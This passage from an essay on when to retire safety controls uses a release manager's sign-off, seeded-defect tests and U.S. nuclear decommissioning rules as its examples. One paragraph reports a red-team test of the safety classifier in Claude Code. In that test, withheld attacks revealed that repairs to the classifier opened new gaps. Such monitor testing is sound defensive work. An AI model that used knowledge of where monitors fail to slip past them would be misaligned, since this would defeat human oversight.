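The rule also has to name an owner other than the release manager, since executives in the experiment by Boulding and colleagues made little use of stopping rules they had set for themselves. In Vanderbilt's alert competition, volunteers proposed changes, but the programme's sponsors decided on them or passed them to a clinical committee, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center. This separation mattered because the volunteers could win prizes for their overall impact on the system, which gave them a reason to cut too much. At the software company, the quality team could run the test and the director responsible for customer data could decide.

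A deadline for the decision keeps the test result from going unused, as the airport auditors' findings did. The director has one month after the test to decide. If the director doesn't decide by then, the sign-off stays and the question goes to the chief executive.

Finally, the rule describes what would bring the control back. The sign-off could return if data defects clearly rise among releases that skip it.

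### From test result to decision

In the table below, "high" and "low" mean above and below the break-even sensitivity. A hazard counts as gone only if it would stay absent without the control.

| Measured sensitivity | Hazard present | Hazard gone |
|---|---|---|
| High | Keep the control, however quiet it is, and test it again on schedule | Retire it in stages and keep the means to restore it |
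| Low | Repair, redesign or replace it, and stop relying on it in the meantime | Retire it without spending money on repairs |

Evidence that a hazard is gone must come from a source other than the control itself, especially in the bottom row. If developers submit safe releases only because they expect a review, the hazard belongs in the left-hand column.

### A sign-off with 400 approvals

Suppose the manager approves 400 releases and rejects none. By the rule of three, the sign-off's true firing rate is below about 0.75%. That limit alone doesn't justify retiring the sign-off, because one that caught 40% of dangerous releases, the break-even rate, would reject only 0.4% of all releases. Four of the 400 approved releases later damaged customers' data. A sign-off at break-even would miss all four 13% of the time, so the record looks bad but doesn't settle whether to retire the sign-off.

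The quality team then plants its 30 defects and the manager catches 4, or 13%. The 95% interval runs from about 4% to 31%, so its upper end is below 40%. A sign-off with a true catch rate of 40% would catch 4 or fewer of the 30 in about one test in 660.

The test probably also overstates the share of dangerous releases the manager would catch in normal work. With 30 seeds among about 200 ordinary releases, roughly 14% of what the manager saw was dangerous, compared with 1% in normal work, and people catch a larger share of what they are looking for when it is common.

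At 13%, the sign-off prevents about half a harmful release in every 400, which is worth about $27,000 but costs $80,000 of the manager's time. If the automated tests also catch three of those four defects, the manager's contribution falls to 1 in 30.

The sign-off therefore belongs in the bottom left of the table, and the company should redesign or replace it. Abolishing it at once would be riskier, for two reasons. The break-even figure depends on a prevalence estimated from four harmful releases, and the true prevalence could be as high as 2.5%, which would lower break-even to about 16%, within the interval for the manager's sensitivity. The test also didn't measure deterrence. If the sign-off discourages developers from submitting just over one more dangerous release in every 400, it breaks even.

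A redesign could give the manager a list of every change that touches customers' data instead of a summary of the whole release. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports suggestions from the consultant Leigh Coney for people who review AI output, such as rotating the work among teams and naming one person each week to look for missed errors. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are. High confidence with low accuracy would be a sign of complacency. The article doesn't report any tests of these ideas, so the company would have to test them itself.

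A redesign needs to be tested on new defects, because the people who made it have seen the old ones. When Apollo Research tested the classifier in Claude Code, it withheld a set of attacks from Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo found that it caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. A repair can create new gaps, so the second test should also cover the kinds of defect that the old sign-off handled well.

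### Retiring a control because the hazard has gone

The right-hand column of the decision table has a detailed precedent in the dismantling of nuclear sites. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Integration of Environment, Safety, and Health into Facility Disposition Activities* (2005) sets out when a contractor may withdraw a safety control as the work proceeds. It gives three criteria:

- The hazardous condition no longer exists.
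- The hazardous substance has changed into a form that spreads less easily.
- The substance has gone, or so little remains that a release would no longer be a concern.

They do not include how often the control has operated. One of the department's examples is the alarm that warns of a criticality accident, an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction. A site needs this alarm for as long as it holds enough fissile material for such an accident. Even if the alarm never sounded during the site's lifetime, that would not be a reason to remove it.

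In the safety analysis that the department approves, the contractor proposes in advance the conditions for withdrawing each control. Once the contractor verifies that the conditions are met, it notifies the department and retires the control, without having to revise and resubmit the analysis. The difficult argument over these conditions therefore takes place before anyone is impatient to finish. This arrangement closely resembles a kill condition, though it is triggered when the hazard disappears rather than when the control fails.

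Retiring a control removes it from the set of protections that the U.S. Department of Energy's approval depends on. The control may stay switched on, because the building may still need it for emergencies or to protect the people inside. The analysis should also describe any further precautions needed once the control is retired. The department's examples are a more frequent fire watch and lower limits on combustible material.

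The department warns against retiring controls too early and against choosing rules for people to follow over working equipment. It allows exceptions. For example, an old, poorly maintained sprinkler system may be too unreliable to count on, so limits on combustible material and ignition sources could supplement or replace it. But no single layer should be the site's only protection against a serious accident.

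The rules also protect a control's function rather than a particular device. Ventilation, for example, keeps the air pressure lower inside the sealed cabinets where people handle radioactive material. As workers remove the cabinets, fewer fans can maintain the same pressure difference, so the site can require that difference without specifying the number of fans. Similarly, the software company could require someone independent to check every change to customers' data, without requiring the release manager's signature.

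Proving that a hazard is gone can be hard because records at old sites may be missing. Contractors then interview former employees, walk through the building and take samples. If they use instruments to estimate how much material remains, they have to allow for measurement error. Dismantling can also make a hazard temporarily worse. For example, cleaning a furnace contaminated with plutonium may loosen material stuck to the surface, and the site may then need temporary ventilation that wasn't in the original plan.

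If workers discover unknown radioactive material that could spread, they may have to turn the building's ventilation back on, but the contractor must first verify that the system works reliably. Anyone who plans to restore a retired control should likewise expect to verify that it works reliably before using it.

The U.S. Department of Energy replaced the 2005 edition in March 2016 with *Preparation of documented safety analysis for decommissioning and environmental restoration activities* (2016). The approach in the 2005 edition suits hazards that people can measure and remove. Every software release brings new defects, so the company could use this approach only in special cases, such as when it deletes its last database of customer records.

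### Taking a control away in stages

A company can remove a control more safely by first running it alongside its replacement. For a few months, the company records the replacement's result for every release, while the manager still decides whether to approve it. The company also tests both controls with the same planted defects and looks closely at those that only one catches. If only the manager catches a certain kind of defect, the replacement isn't ready for releases where that kind could occur.

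The company then withdraws the sign-off from some releases, starting with a random selection of those that can do little damage, so it can compare low-risk releases with and without the sign-off. Damaged data is too rare to use for this comparison, as serious injuries were on the construction sites, so the company needs a more common sign of carelessness, such as releases failing the automated data tests the first time. If 10% fail with the sign-off, the company needs about 160 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% without it (one-sided, at the 5% level). It could collect that many in under a year.

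This comparison also measures deterrence, which the seeded test could not. If developers take less care once they know no manager will look, more of their releases will fail the automated tests.

Anthropic also withdrew its permission prompts in stages, but by type of customer rather than by risk. The switch was easy to reverse because auto mode ignores users' broad rules that let commands run without asking but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again when the user leaves the mode. A company that retires a sign-off could likewise keep the old form and the list of trained reviewers.

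Monitoring should continue after the last stage, though it can become lighter. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Deactivation Implementation Guide* (1999) describes this for closed sites awaiting demolition. As crews remove hazards and shut down unneeded systems, there is less to inspect and maintain, but inspections continue, adjusted to what remains. The software company could reread a few releases a month and occasionally plant a defect to test the replacement. It should also tell everyone who relied on the sign-off that it has ended.

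### Objections to kill conditions

Reviewers who know that a year without rejections will trigger an inquiry can reject something to look active. The release manager could send back four sound releases a year, reach a firing rate of 1% and never set off the trigger. The company would pay for the delays and be no safer. This is a good argument against setting any target for the firing rate or using that rate as the only trigger. It is weaker against a rule with a scheduled seeded test. A manager who rejected releases at random would have to turn down more than half of them to expect 17 catches out of 30, and the count of sound releases rejected would reveal the pattern. Managers could still learn to recognise the planted defects, so the quality team has to keep changing them.

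Seeded tests also take up the release manager's time and can damage trust. In this example, reviewing 30 extra releases takes only $6,000 of the manager's time, although building realistic defects will cost more. The damage to trust is harder to estimate. People who feel that their employer is trying to catch them out may become defensive or hide their mistakes. To reduce this risk, the company can tell staff that it plants defects without saying when, and can promise not to use the results in anybody's appraisal. In American Banker's account, Coney recommends sharing the results anonymously with the whole team, but that isn't possible with a single release manager, so the promise about appraisals matters more in that case. Some resentment will probably remain, which is a reason to reserve the tests for controls that guard against serious harm.

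For catastrophic hazards, there may never be any outcome data. A company can still test a gas alarm with a simulated leak, and it can follow the nuclear model and retire the alarm once the dangerous material has gone. If nobody can simulate the hazard convincingly, a test can show that a control is broken but not that it is good enough. The break-even calculation also becomes much less useful. If a dangerous release cost $50 million rather than $50,000, the sign-off would break even at a sensitivity of 0.04%, and nearly any check would seem worth keeping. It is better to compare the sign-off with other uses of the same money. If a different check caught 60% of dangerous releases for $80,000 a year, a sign-off that caught 13% would be a poor choice however large the harm.

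When the law requires a control, a kill condition can't authorise removing it, but it can specify what else happens after a failed test. The organisation can cut the control to the legal minimum, as with safety paperwork, and add another that works. It can also give the regulator the test results and ask for a change. The nuclear rules offer a precedent, since they show a regulator agreeing in advance to the conditions for removing a required control.

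A team might also use the rule to get rid of checks it finds inconvenient. Patrick Hall of George Washington University's business school told American Banker that companies will always have a commercial incentive to remove the human reviewer, because AI agents and people together cost more than agents alone. He also described a pressure to hide what the reviewers cost. If an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them, a company may prefer to report only the three minutes. Both pressures distort the break-even figure, so somebody outside the team should check the costs that go into it.

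Fixing the pass marks beforehand and assigning the test to an independent group make abuse harder, but a determined team could still plant defects that no reviewer could find and then declare the control a failure. One safeguard is to give the same defects to a skilled reviewer who has plenty of time. If that person can't find them either, the test is weak evidence about the control. The director should also review the outcomes of the team's tests over several years. A team whose tests always lead to retiring controls rather than repairing them may be choosing its targets for convenience.
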